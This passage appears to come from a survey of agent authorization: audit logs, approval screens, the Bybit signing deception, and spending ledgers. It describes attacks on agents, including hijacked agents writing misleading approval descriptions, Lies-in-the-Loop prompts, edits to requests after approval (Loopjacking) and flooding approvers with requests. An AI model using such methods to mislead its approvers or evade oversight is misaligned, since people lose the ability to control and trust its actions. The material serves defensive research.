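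That is a serious gap, because the most recent receipts are often the ones an operator would want to hide. Farley's draft addresses it with a signed statement of the number of receipts and the last digest, stored where the operator can't rewrite it. The draft leaves the storage location up to each deployment. Without such a statement, an auditor may report that the receipts are unaltered but not that the set is complete.

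A third proposal, *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026), lets the caller sign the same record as the agent that carried out the call. Neither party could invent a fully signed record alone, but the caller's signature is optional.

### When readers see different logs

Merkle proofs alone don't stop the operator of a public log from keeping two trees, one with a false authorization and one without it, and showing the first to the bank and the second to the owner. This is called a split view, or equivocation. Both the bank and the owner would receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs, and the owner could search the log every day without finding the false authorization.

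The deception fails if the bank and the owner compare the roots they received. They would find two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the log's operator, which would prove that the operator had cheated. Banks and their customers are unlikely to compare roots themselves, so the usual remedy is a group of independent witnesses who collect the roots, check that each is consistent with the last, and publish or sign what they have seen.

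The proposals for agents mostly leave it to other systems or specifications to ensure that everyone sees the same history. Nelson acknowledges that a hash chain does not detect split views or the removal of the latest entries, and recommends, but does not require, sending the roots to an independently monitored SCITT service. Birkholz and colleagues require a SCITT log to have a single history, but leave the data structure that ensures this to other specifications. Farley states that the decision receipt format does not show whether all verifiers have seen the same history. A bank that relies on a log without witnesses therefore still has to trust the log's operator.

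SCITT also allows an issuer to register the same statement with several services. If the bank required receipts from two independent logs, both operators would have to hide the entry to deceive the owner.

### What an entry leaves open

Birkholz and colleagues say that registration proves who made a statement but not that the statement is true. If an operator misled the owner about a payment, the log entry for that payment would still be valid. They respond that later statements can correct earlier ones without erasing them, so a reader can see both and judge the issuer by its history.

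Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others, so recipients should refuse any signed statement that lacks a receipt from a log they trust. A thief who had stolen the owner's key would then have to publish the false authorization before the bank would accept it. But the rule protects the owner only if the bank enforces it and doesn't also accept ordinary bearer tokens for the same payments.

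Even an honest and complete log of decisions doesn't show what happened next. Farley warns that an "allow" receipt proves that a gateway permitted an action, not that the action took place, and suggests a second receipt after the tool has replied. A gateway in front of postmark-mcp, for example, would have accurately recorded each email request but missed the hidden recipient, which the tool server added afterwards. Only a record made by the mail service could have included that recipient.

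### Someone has to look, and in time

Anyone with access to a SCITT log can audit it, but the standard can't ensure that anyone does. A busy agent could produce more records than its owner would ever read. Nelson proposes automating part of the work. The agent must record refused actions as well as permitted ones, because a sudden run of unusual refusals can be an early sign of prompt injection. It must also alert the user if the operator's instructions no longer match the receipt. A hijacked agent could suppress both signals, so an independent monitor would be more reliable.

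The owner may also discover a false authorization too late. If the bank transfers 4,200 euros at noon and the owner finds out that evening, the log can help establish who was responsible, but it can't return the money. The evidence may still be valuable if the bank can reverse the payment or if there is a dispute over who must bear the loss, though Birkholz and colleagues leave liability outside their design. It is much less useful after an agent has published confidential files.

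Nelson and Racioppi both respond by combining the record with prevention. Mandato refuses calls outside the mandate as they arrive. Nelson's receipt enters the log before the agent starts, so an owner watching the log has a chance to cancel the receipt. But Nelson recommends that cancellations reach all verifiers within 60 seconds, and an agent can submit a payment faster than that.

### Private data in a permanent record

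An entry for the invoice could reveal the supplier, the amount and the time of payment to anyone who reads the log, and nobody could delete the entry later. Nelson's receipts may also contain the operator's full instructions, which many companies consider confidential. The draft allows the operator to store the text elsewhere and publish only its digest.

As with the order digests in AP2, someone could still guess the hidden data, since only 10 million amounts in whole cents are possible below 100,000 euros. Farley therefore adds at least 16 random bytes, called a salt, to every hidden field before computing its digest. The digests form a small Merkle tree, and the signed receipt contains only its root. The company can later give an auditor the amount, its salt and a short inclusion proof without revealing the supplier. Racioppi also replaces sensitive details in Mandato's records with digests,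 to avoid storing personal data in bulk.

These methods still reveal when entries appear and in what order, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that outsiders may learn something from both. Hiding the contents also makes the log less useful for detecting fraud. The owner might still notice an unexpected entry signed with their own key, but an outside monitor who sees only salted digests can't tell whether a payment went to the supplier or to a thief.

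## Do people see what they are approving?

A valid signature proves that a key signed a message, but not that the key's owner understood what the message would do. If the owner's phone displays a payment to a supplier but signs a payment to a thief, the bank's signature check still succeeds. The largest cryptocurrency theft on record relied on such a mismatch.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Bybit kept the money in a Safe{Wallet} multisignature wallet, which released funds only after at least three people had signed. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the signers thought they were approving a routine internal transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of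 the wallet.

Forensic investigators traced the deception to Safe{Wallet}'s website:

- Safe and the security company Mandiant found that the attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer on 4 February. They then hijacked the developer's sessions with Amazon's cloud, which got them past multi-factor authentication, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025).
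- Verichains examined the signers' machines and concluded that someone had replaced a script on the website on 19 February. The new script was designed to act during Bybit's next transaction, as The Daily Hodl (2025) reports.
- Sygnia found the altered script in a Chrome browser's cache. It had disappeared from the website two minutes after the theft, according to Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*.

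The website worked normally for other customers. When a Bybit signer was about to sign, the script substituted the attackers' transaction, obtained the signature and restored the original details. Rivas and colleagues infer that the remaining signers also saw the transfer they expected. Bybit said the attack "masked the signing interface", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (2025).

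The wallet's program on the Ethereum network was in the bank's position. It received enough valid signatures from the right keys, and the signatures matched the transaction it was about to execute. Requiring three signers gave little extra protection because all three relied on the same website. A company that requires two people to approve a large payment, as in Schrock's wire transfer example, has the same weakness if both read the details from the same compromised source.

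### Why the signers' own devices did not save them

The signers had one more chance to notice on their hardware wallets, small devices that held their keys and had screens the website could not alter. According to Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster*, the final signer, Bybit's chief executive Ben Zhou, admitted that he did not fully check the transaction on the device.

But checking would have been difficult. Rivas and colleagues compared how the genuine and false transactions would have looked in common wallets. Some devices list a transaction's fields, while others make the user sign without seeing them, which the industry calls blind signing. Even with the fields visible, the main clues were an unfamiliar address, a long string of code and an operation type of 1 instead of the usual 0. Type 1 lets outside code act with the wallet's authority. Bybit had legitimately approved a similar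 type 1 transaction on 14 January, so a signer who noticed the 1 could still have thought it normal.

Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet whose transactions a device can display in readable form, and an internal service that compares each transaction with preset rules. Blockworks dismissed several vendors' claims that their products would have prevented the theft, but agreed that strict signing rules would have helped. A rule that the wallet may send money only to known addresses doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

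Safe now rejects proposals whose signature does not match the transaction data, but attackers who control the website could still change what it displays.

### What counts as an independent approval

The Bybit attackers did not have the signers' keys, but they controlled what the signers read. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill require an approval to withstand attempts both to forge it and to deceive the person giving it. They first define what a compromised agent can reach: its memory, its tools, the chats it can read or write, the machine it runs on and any credentials stored there. An approval is independent if an attacker who controls all of this has a negligible chance of getting an action executed without an honest person's approval.

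A "reply yes to continue" message in the agent's own chat adds little protection, because a compromised agent writes the question and may be able to supply the answer. Signing in to a website can fail in a similar way. A password and a one-time code are normally two separate checks, but if someone types both into the same fake page, the attacker gets both at once.

Kodathala and colleagues break the definition down into seven properties:

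| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Independence | Nothing the agent controls can read, forge, answer or reuse the approval |
| Effect binding | The action that runs has the digest the person signed |
| Single use | An approval expires and causes at most one execution |
| Trusted display | Trusted code writes the approval screen from the action itself, and different actions look different |
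| Outside verification | Anyone with the person's public key can check what the key signed |
| Limited scope | A permission for similar actions fixes every detail the person did not explicitly leave open |
| Flood resistance | The agent cannot win approval by asking repeatedly |

Chat-based approval has already failed to provide an independent check. Kodathala and colleagues cite a two-week study in which researchers attacked agents that communicated over Discord. In one case, an outsider changed their display name to the owner's, and the agent gave them administrative access. In another, two agents rightly distrusted an email, but then tried to verify it by asking the owner to confirm their identity from an account that might itself have been compromised.

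### Misleading approval screens

In September 2025 the security company Checkmarx reported a technique it calls Lies-in-the-Loop, which targets the prompts that ask a person to approve an agent's action. According to Security Boulevard's *Checkmarx Surfaces Lies-in-the-Middle Attack to Compromise AI Tools* (2025), its researchers got Claude Code to present a plan that looked safe and then run a command of their choice. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* reports that an attacker can influence the text of the prompt, so the person approves a harmful action that is described as harmless.

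Kodathala and colleagues defined twelve kinds of attack on approvals and ran the applicable ones against three existing designs. They tested the AP2 reference code that checks purchases against a person's mandate; Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which ties approvals to exact actions; and elicitation, the MCP feature that lets a tool server ask the user a question.

| Attack | AP2 | Microsoft's toolkit | MCP elicitation |
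|---|---|---|---|
| Use two amounts that cancel out in a check | Failed | Failed | Not applicable |
| Put an extra recipient in an unexpected field | Failed | Failed | Not applicable |
| Stretch a standing permission to a new action | Failed | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Hide text with invisible characters | Not applicable | Not applicable | Succeeded |
| Imitate the screen's trusted labels | Not applicable | Failed | Succeeded |
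| Make two different actions look identical | Partly succeeded | Not applicable | Succeeded |
| Exploit ambiguity in how software encodes the approval | Not applicable | Partly succeeded | Not applicable |
| Change the action after approval | Not applicable | Failed | Partly succeeded |
| Flood the person with requests | Not applicable | Partly succeeded | Not applicable |
| Split a payment to stay below a limit | Partly succeeded | Not applicable | Not applicable |

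The other two attacks, registering a false key and taking over the page that requests the signature, did not apply to any of the three designs.

AP2's signed mandates withstood every attack on the link between approval and payment, but its sample approval screen did not identify the payee reliably. The mandate fixes the payee's identifier, while the screen shows a name the merchant chose, so two payees can look the same. In addition, two payments that are each within a budget can together exceed it unless the company using AP2 keeps a running total.

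Microsoft's toolkit was the strongest of the three. Its digest covers the whole action, so any later change causes a mismatch. The toolkit writes some decimal numbers in a non-standard way, so another company's software might compute a different digest, but this problem could only block genuine actions. The toolkit also accepted 50 pending requests at once, because its designers leave rate limits to the surrounding system.

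The MCP results are the most worrying for the invoice payment. A tool server writes the question, and MCP's software passes the text to the client unchanged. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical questions, and both went ahead once the client accepted. A hostile tool server could therefore ask the owner to approve paying the supplier 4,200 euros and then pay someone else. The tests covered elicitation through a form in the client, but the MCP specification already tells developers to handle sensitive requests on a separate web page.

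Approvers can miss a harmful action when a compromised agent writes the description they see. In one example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The compromised agent adds a blind copy to an attacker's address, as postmark-mcp did, and describes everything except the copy. All 15 language models tested as approvers approved the request when they saw the agent's description and refused it when trusted software listed both recipients.

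### Actions that change after approval

An accurate screen is not enough if the action can change after the person approves it. Kumar (2026) tested this in *Loopjacking* on several products for building or running agents. In the main experiment, a user could start and continue a task but needed an administrator to approve a transfer. The administrator saw and approved a mock transfer of 20 units to a known vendor. The user then changed the pending request to 2,000 units for a different account.

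Agno, one of the products, executed the altered transfer under the administrator's approval. It checked that an approval existed and that the request had the same identifier, but not that the amount and account matched what the administrator had approved. Kumar reproduced the fault in seven releases, the last of them version 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues later found it in version 3.1.3.

LangGraph's server had a similar fault in 12 tested versions, but only when its settings let someone other than the approver edit a pending request. A stricter setting prevented the attack. In OpenClaw, the action did not change, but the approval screen showed only part of the command that the agent then executed. Its developers fixed this in the next release. OpenAI's Agents SDK rejected altered actions.

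Kumar chose the products to cover different designs, so the results do not show how common the problem is. A script approved each action as soon as the correct screen appeared, so the tests measured the software and not human attention. The specification for Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, now includes a warning that a task is not authorized just because it is waiting for authorization. The software that carries out the task must define what the person authorized and check it when the action runs.

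### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes, the software packages that developers use to run agents. Some offer more than one way to ask for approval, and others offer none, so the researchers could measure effect binding for eight approval mechanisms:

| Result | Approval mechanism |
|---|---|
| Passed | OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval of code, MCP's Python software kit |
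| Partly passed | Google ADK |
| Failed | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI's check before a tool call |

Google ADK rejected altered confirmations, but someone who could write to its stored sessions could still change the action. In the four frameworks that failed, someone with more ordinary access could change it, for example by resuming a paused task with an altered history. The researchers rate CrewAI's fault as minor.

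In five mechanisms, the agent could also execute an approved action twice if someone restored the task to an earlier state, because the approval had no expiry time or single-use number of its own. None of the seven mechanisms tested for flooding limited the number of approval requests. In five runtimes, a single model turn created 20 pending approvals.

These results describe what developers get by default, but a careful team can add its own approval screen, single-use numbers and restrictions on who may resume a task. The audit leaves out Claude Code, Codex and Cursor because they are proprietary and the researchers did not run their planned tests on them.

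### A gateway that writes its own approval screen

To test a stronger design, Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called Agent Step-Up (ASU). It uses a passkey, like the designs for signing each action, but it also controls what the person sees. For the invoice, it would work as follows:

1. The agent proposes the payment. The gateway converts it to a standard description d and computes the digest h = H(C(d)), where C again stands for the canonical form.
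2. If the policy requires approval, the gateway stores the payment and gives the agent only a reference number, id.
3. The gateway sends an approval page directly to the owner's phone. Trusted code creates the page from d.
4. If the owner agrees, the passkey signs H(C(h, id, n, g)) together with a fixed label. Here n is a new random number, and g is the digest of any permission for similar payments that the owner chooses to add.
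5. The gateway verifies the signature, marks the approval as used and executes the stored payment. If the agent has meanwhile submitted different details, the gateway refuses.

Several rules prevent the approval page from misleading people. The title lists every recipient, and the page makes invisible characters visible. It marks field names chosen by the agent so that they can't pass for trusted labels. The agent may add an explanation, but the page keeps it in a collapsed box labelled as untrusted.

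The owner can allow similar payments without another signature, but the gateway fixes the recipient and limits the amount and number of uses. If the owner's actions reach five or total $200 within ten minutes, the gateway requires approval again, regardless of earlier permissions. This prevents an agent from splitting a large payment into small ones that need no approval.

In its basic form, ASU still requires the bank to trust the gateway, because the gateway makes the payment itself. In another mode, the gateway issues a short-lived signed token containing h, and the receiving system checks the token against the action.

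### What the proofs assume

Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that either proves a protocol's security properties or finds an attack. In their model, the attacker controls the agent, chooses every tool call and sees all the signatures. Tamarin proved that ASU executes an action only if the person approved that exact action, and at most once per approval. The researchers checked 53 statements in total, including some they expected to be false, and got the expected answer for each.

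The proof that the person approved the exact action depends on three assumptions. Tamarin found an attack whenever the researchers removed one of them:

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The person decides from the trusted part of the screen | The agent's explanation describes a payment of 5 to Alice, and the person approves a payment of 500 to an attacker |
| Only the phone's owner can register the first passkey | The agent registers its own key and approves its own actions |
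| The page that requests the signature is honest | The page displays one action and has the phone sign another |

The Bybit theft shows why the last assumption matters. The attackers controlled the page that requested the signatures, and ASU would also fail if someone took over its approval page. The owner may be even less likely to notice the tampering on a phone than on a hardware wallet, because a passkey signs a digest without displaying what it covers.

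In both cases of deception, the signature still matches the action that ran. An auditor would find a valid signature from the person who was misled, but could not tell from it what that person had seen.

### Trusted screens against forged descriptions

The researchers then compared ASU with weaker forms of approval. They ran 27,108 scripted trials, along with 609 combinations of a user's task and an injected attack from AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test AgentCap. No people took part; the approvers were simple programs, each following an assumed pattern of behaviour. One compared every detail on the screen with the task. Another overlooked some differences, for example missing a small change to an email address 20% of the time. A third treated whatever the agent wrote as true.

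Without effect binding, an approval covered only the session, and attackers could change an approved action, repeat it or extend it to a new recipient every time. All of these attacks failed against ASU, as expected from its design, because it executes only the stored action.

The value of a trusted screen depended on the approver. In the AgentDojo tests, a compromised agent described the user's expected action while requesting a harmful one:

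| Simulated approver | What the approver sees | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the screen with the task | The agent's description | 54% |
| Compares the screen with the task | ASU's trusted screen | 3% |
| Believes the agent's explanation | ASU's trusted screen with the explanation | 54% |
| Believes the agent's explanation | ASU's trusted screen without the explanation | 5% |

The remaining 3% came from actions that the policy allowed without asking, such as fetching a web page. The 54% in the third row matters more for real deployments. A trusted screen gave no protection to an approver who read only the agent's explanation, even though the explanation was marked as untrusted. Leaving the explanation out is safer unless tests with real people show that they ignore it.

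Attacks also succeeded more often when the screen showed too little. With the approver that sometimes overlooks differences and an agent that described its actions truthfully, 20% of attacks succeeded when the screen showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% for the full screen. A payee and an amount may be enough for a bank transfer, but they don't reveal an extra recipient or an altered message in an email.

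### Language models as approvers

Some agents now send approval requests to another language model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine companies on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. They gave each model either the agent's description or ASU's trusted screen, with and without the agent's explanation.

The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted screen. The worst model refused 90% with the screen, compared with 52% for the best model with only the description. Most of the difference came from information that the description left out. When an attack used a web address with a look-alike letter, the models refused it 96% of the time from the description alone, because the agent had repeated the suspicious address there.

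The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests on the trusted screen, compared with none when they read descriptions. Most of these refusals occurred because the researchers had filled messages with placeholder text to avoid using real documents, and the models objected to sending a placeholder instead of a report. Without the 88 refusals that cited placeholders, the rate would have been about 2%. The detection rate would still be high, at 92%, even if every refused attack where the model mentioned a placeholder were counted as missed.

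Unlike the simulated approver that believed the agent, these models were hardly affected by the agent's explanation once the trusted details were on the screen. This result is useful for companies that use automated reviewers, but it doesn't show whether a tired employee would read the details too.

### No measured benefit from a second device

Kodathala and colleagues also compared approval on a phone with approval on the same trusted screen shown on the agent's own machine. The results were identical in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons. The other three differed because only the phone version offered permissions for similar actions.

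The researchers report this as a negative result, but their attackers controlled the agent and not the machine's display, so a second screen could not have helped. A phone is useful in the situation they did not test, where malware on the computer can change the approval screen or click the button. The phone also holds the key that lets outsiders verify the approval. Separate hardware does not help much, though, unless people can understand what it shows. At Bybit, the signers had a second device, but its screen was too hard to interpret.

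### Approval fatigue

Even if the screen is accurate, an attacker can succeed by sending requests until the person approves one without reading it. In the flooding tests by Kodathala and colleagues, the agent made up to 30 harmful requests in one session. When the simulated approver sometimes overlooked differences and there were no limits, at least one request got through in every session. ASU then allowed only one pending request per session and six calls a minute, and locked the agent out after three refusals. The attack still succeeded in 45% to 60% of sessions.

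Simple arithmetic shows why limits are not enough. If a person misses each harmful request with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake before three refusals is

1 − (1 − p)³

With p = 0.2, this is about 49%. Halving the error rate to 0.1 would still leave a 27% chance.

Asking more often can also make each decision worse. In another simulation, fatigue from each prompt made the approver more likely to accept the next one. Asking about every action let 35% of attacks succeed, while asking only about amounts and new payees let 31% succeed. Most of the attacks that succeeded under the narrower policy used actions it never asked about. The ranking of the policies also changed when the researchers assumed a different rate of fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly finds, using a different model, that asking a person about more actions can make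 a system less safe overall. Neither study measured fatigue in real people.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run a short setup script can look routine even though the script may contain any instructions. The reports cover only cases where harm occurred, so they do not show how often approval prevented it.

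*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Code review can miss the harm from such actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than others did. The survey cannot show why, and its data are self-reported.

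### An experiment with real people

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. Every prompt described the action accurately in plain language.

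In one group, 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 96 of the 238 unnecessary actions (40.3%). Some of these actions could seem helpful, so approving them was not always careless. For example, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But about a third let it read private messages, read recent bank transactions or permanently delete an old timesheet. Excluding the airport call, people still approved 32% of the unnecessary actions.

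A second group saw only ten prompts, because a language model had approved the other actions automatically. This group approved 46.1% of the unnecessary actions. People in the third group first wrote general rules, such as requiring the assistant to ask before spending money, and saw an average of 10.9 prompts. They approved 66.8% of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. Fewer prompts did not make people more selective in this experiment.

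The comparison with the third group needs some caution, because its members' own rules determined which prompts they saw and Yan recruited some of them after random assignment had ended. The session took about 11 minutes, so it cannot show what happens after months of daily use, and it put no real money or data at risk.

The experiment measured whether people refuse an action that nobody had requested when the screen describes it truthfully. It did not test whether they notice a false account number or a hidden recipient. Participants in all three groups rated their control as high, including the group that approved the most unnecessary actions.

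## Can permission given in advance cover what an agent later does?

People approve many unnecessary actions when an agent asks about each one, and an agent that stops at every step saves them little work. Most published schemes therefore rely on a scope, a set of limits that a person approves before the agent starts. Capability tokens, AP2's open mandates and Nelson's delegation receipts all work this way. A bank can check that a payment is within the scope, but the person who approved the scope may not have wanted that payment.

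### The gap between scope and intent

Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The permission's scope fixes the purpose, destination and date and sets a limit of $1,500. The agent finds a fare of $847, but a hijacked agent could buy a ticket for $1,490 instead. The payment service would receive a valid permission and an amount below the limit, but not the other fares, so it could not detect that a cheaper ticket existed.

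A signature on the permission would not show that the person intended this particular purchase, because a language model turns the person's goal into actions and leaves no cryptographic record of how it did so. Surapani and colleagues conclude that more cryptography cannot solve this problem. The two remedies they name are having a person approve consequential actions and using formal methods to prove that an action falls within the original instruction.

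How far this argument applies depends on how much the scope leaves open. If the owner signs one payment with a fixed payee and amount, the model has almost nothing left to interpret. Cryptography can then provide most of the protection, but only because a person has already decided on the exact action. If the scope is broader, a stronger signature would not narrow what the agent is allowed to do.

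*Sapien* (2026) offers some evidence from its policy engine, which takes an agent's earlier calls into account. The evaluation assumes that a hijacked agent can make any series of calls the policy allows, and counts the attacks that the policy rules out. On 949 attacks from AgentDojo, Sapien blocked 93.2% to 95.2%, depending on the model, while a simple list of allowed tools blocked 82.7% to 86.8%. Toolathlon is a harder test because its attacks use tools that the user's task also needs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien blocked 64.6% of 212 attacks there, compared with 32.4% for the list.

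In more than four-fifths of the attacks that got past Sapien on each benchmark, telling a harmful call from a legitimate one required understanding what the call meant. Others exploited badly written rules. For example, one rule specified which payment the agent could edit but not who the new recipient could be. A signature would not have helped with either problem, so the results support Surapani and colleagues. The results also show that better rules can close much of the gap without new cryptography.

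### Three scopes for the invoice

Suppose that a hostile orchestrator holds the company's permission and tries to take as much money as it can. Let m be the largest payment allowed, n the number of payments a day, d the number of days and B the total cap. The loss is then at most

min(B, m × n × d)

| Permission | Calculation | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| One named invoice of 4,200 euros | 4,200 × 1 × 1 | €4,200 |
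| Any invoice up to 5,000 euros for 30 days, with no total cap | 5,000 × 10 × 30 | €1,500,000 at ten payments a day |
| Any invoice up to 5,000 euros for 30 days, with a total cap of 10,000 euros | min(10,000, 1,500,000) | €10,000 |

The orchestrator can steal the 4,200 euros only if the permission doesn't specify the receiving account. If it specifies the supplier's account, the worst the orchestrator can do is pay a real bill at a bad time, for example during a dispute.

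Ten payments a day is an assumption. The uncapped permission doesn't limit the number of payments, so in practice the account balance would be the limit. At that assumed rate, halving the maximum payment to 2,500 euros would still expose 750,000 euros. A total cap limits the loss however fast the orchestrator works, and splitting a large payment into small ones doesn't get around it.

The cap also limits legitimate payments. A company with 30,000 euros of invoices a month would reach the 10,000-euro cap after paying a third of that amount, and the owner would have to renew the permission twice to pay the rest.

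### Harm assembled from permitted calls

Permitted actions can combine in less obvious ways than payments adding up. In an example from *Bounded Agents* (2026), an agent reads a confidential document and then sends a message outside the company. The agent is allowed to do each of these, and no single permission forbids the leak. A system that judges each request separately will miss the leak, because whether the message is dangerous depends on what the agent read earlier.

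A company could forbid risky pairs of permissions before a task begins. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested such bans on a fictional company. In three departments, the bans removed 11.5% to 13.6% of risk-weighted access but blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks, because many of those tasks need both permissions in a pair. Noyan concludes that the check has to happen while the agent works and needs more detailed permissions.

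Combining information can do harm even if the agent sends nothing. Surapani and colleagues point out that an assistant with access to a calendar, location data, email and contacts may infer a relationship that none of them reveals alone. Similarly, a series of harmless-looking statistical queries to a database can expose a protected record.

The same problem arises when several agents act at once. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. Their company tolerates up to $250,000 of unhedged exposure (commitments whose risk it has not offset) in a trading day. When each order was checked only in isolation, the agents exceeded the company's limit by a factor of 2.4. Charging every order to one shared ledger before it went out kept the total within the limit.

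### Why a total cap needs a shared record

A bank can enforce a limit of 5,000 euros per payment from the token and the request alone. A shared budget is different because it depends on earlier transfers, a distinction that *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) draws for agents in general. If s is the amount already spent and x the new payment, the bank must check that

s + x ≤ B

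A self-contained token cannot supply s, because spending one copy does not change the others. An honest relay could attach the new balance after every payment, but a hostile one would present the old token again.

The record must also be current. Suppose the company has spent 7,000 of its 10,000 euros, and two payments of 3,000 each reach different servers at the bank at the same moment. The record on each server shows 3,000 euros remaining, so both payments go through and total spending reaches 13,000.

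*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, and reproduces such overruns with agents working in parallel. Each agent checks the budget, waits for a model's reply and records its spending only afterwards, so the others pass the same check against the old balance. The remedy is to check the balance and set the money aside in one indivisible operation.

Dividing the budget in advance removes the need for the shared record. In *Concordat* (2026), a framework for structuring agents' work, an agent that delegates a task transfers part of its own allowance, so the two agents cannot spend the same money. The details are easy to get wrong. An early version let an agent transfer a negative amount, which increased its own allowance. The next version fixed this.

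Dividing the budget can also block a payment that the full amount would cover. If four sub-agents each receive 2,500 of the 10,000 euros, none of them can pay the 4,200-euro invoice. Worse, a hostile orchestrator can ignore the division, as it can with capability tokens, so the bank or a service that the orchestrator cannot alter has to keep the running total of spending.

### Reserving money before a payment

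ChainIT's Authority Protocol, which Blackburn and colleagues describe, keeps the total in a reservation ledger. An agent's payment goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes a payment, and software computes the digest of its canonical form.
2. A rules engine checks the agent's authority and limits, and whether anyone has revoked them.
3. The ledger reserves the amount, so that no other request can use it.
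4. If the company's policy requires human approval, a person approves the digest and the system repeats its checks.
5. The service issues a single-use credential for this payment.
6. The software that connects to the payment network recomputes the digest, uses up the credential and submits the payment.

In the white paper's example, an agent may pay approved cloud vendors up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month. With $5,000 left for the month, two proposals for $4,000 each arrive at the same time. The ledger processes them one at a time, reserving money for the first and rejecting the second.

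*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces this method to escrow, a 1986 database technique. If b is the total already reserved and q is the limit of a new instruction, the ledger accepts the instruction only if b + q ≤ B. Since each instruction can spend no more than its reservation, total spending cannot exceed B. If a provider may charge slightly more than the stated limit, the ledger must reserve the extra amount too.

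If a reply is lost, the system has no record of whether the bank has paid. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) keeps the money reserved until the outcome is clear. *Agent libOS* (2026) counts the maximum possible charge if no better figure is available. ChainIT's payment software must determine the outcome before submitting anything again. Each of these rules may make the budget look smaller than it is, which is safer than overspending.

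This caution lets a hijacked agent disrupt the company by proposing payments it never completes. Those proposals would tie up the month's budget until the reservations expire, so the company would lose time but not money.

Blackburn and colleagues report no test of the ledger, and the two $4,000 proposals are only a worked example. They also acknowledge that the protocol cannot stop a hijacked agent that can still use its key from spending the full $25,000 every month. But the money could go only to approved vendors, so a thief would have to control or work with one of them.

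### The seven requirements of Surapani and colleagues

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for authorizing agents and compare them with ten families of existing mechanisms.

| Requirement | What it means | Where existing mechanisms fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Every call traces back through a verified chain to a person | Each organisation verifies only its own part of the chain |
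| Explicit delegation | The permission states the operations, resources, recipients, time, depth and purpose | No shared vocabulary exists for tasks described in ordinary language |
| Narrowing | No program passes on more authority than it received | A recipient cannot verify this if the sender uses different terms |
| Limits on combined use | The task limits what an agent may do with information from several tools together | No mechanism enforces such a limit |
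| Validity over time | Permission ends when the task ends or changes, not only when a token expires | Cancellation does not reliably reach sub-agents and pending calls |
| Enforcement at each call | A control outside the model can refuse any call | No standard ensures that every call passes through such a control |
| Tamper-resistant audit | Records lead back to a person, and nobody can quietly change them | Investigators cannot easily combine records from different organisations |

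Limits on combined use have by far the weakest coverage. Eight of the ten families don't support them at all, and the other two, information-flow control and provenance tokens, support them only partly. The review also applied the requirements to an MCP server with OAuth, Amazon's Bedrock Agents and an illustrative workflow across two organisations. None of the three limited combined use. Surapani and colleagues think that closing this gap will take a new kind of reasoning about sequences of calls, not an improvement to an existing tool.

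A reservation ledger for money does not meet this requirement, which concerns information, because there is no agreed unit for how much a set of emails reveals. The ratings describe only the sources in the review, which states that a rating of "none" does not prove that no mechanism exists. *Bounded Agents*, for instance, keeps a history of each session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), although someone still has to think of a combination before it can be prohibited.

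### Drafting a scope from a test run

Nelson argues that people cannot write a good scope before they have seen the agent work. Some grant too much so that the agent won't get stuck. Others grant too little, meet repeated interruptions and widen the permission out of frustration. Nelson's Scope Discovery procedure runs the agent first and writes the scope afterwards:

1. The agent performs the task in a simulation. Substitutes for email, payments, files and other services return invented data and record every operation.
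2. Software turns the record into a draft scope and a summary in plain language. It flags deletions, payments, program launches, messages to outsiders and any operation that the agent called more than 50 times.
3. The user or the operator reviews the draft, and can add or remove permissions.
4. The user signs the approved scope as part of a delegation receipt.

An agent that only read email in the simulation would get no permission to send it. If a later version of the agent starts sending email, a new test run will show the change before anyone signs a new receipt.

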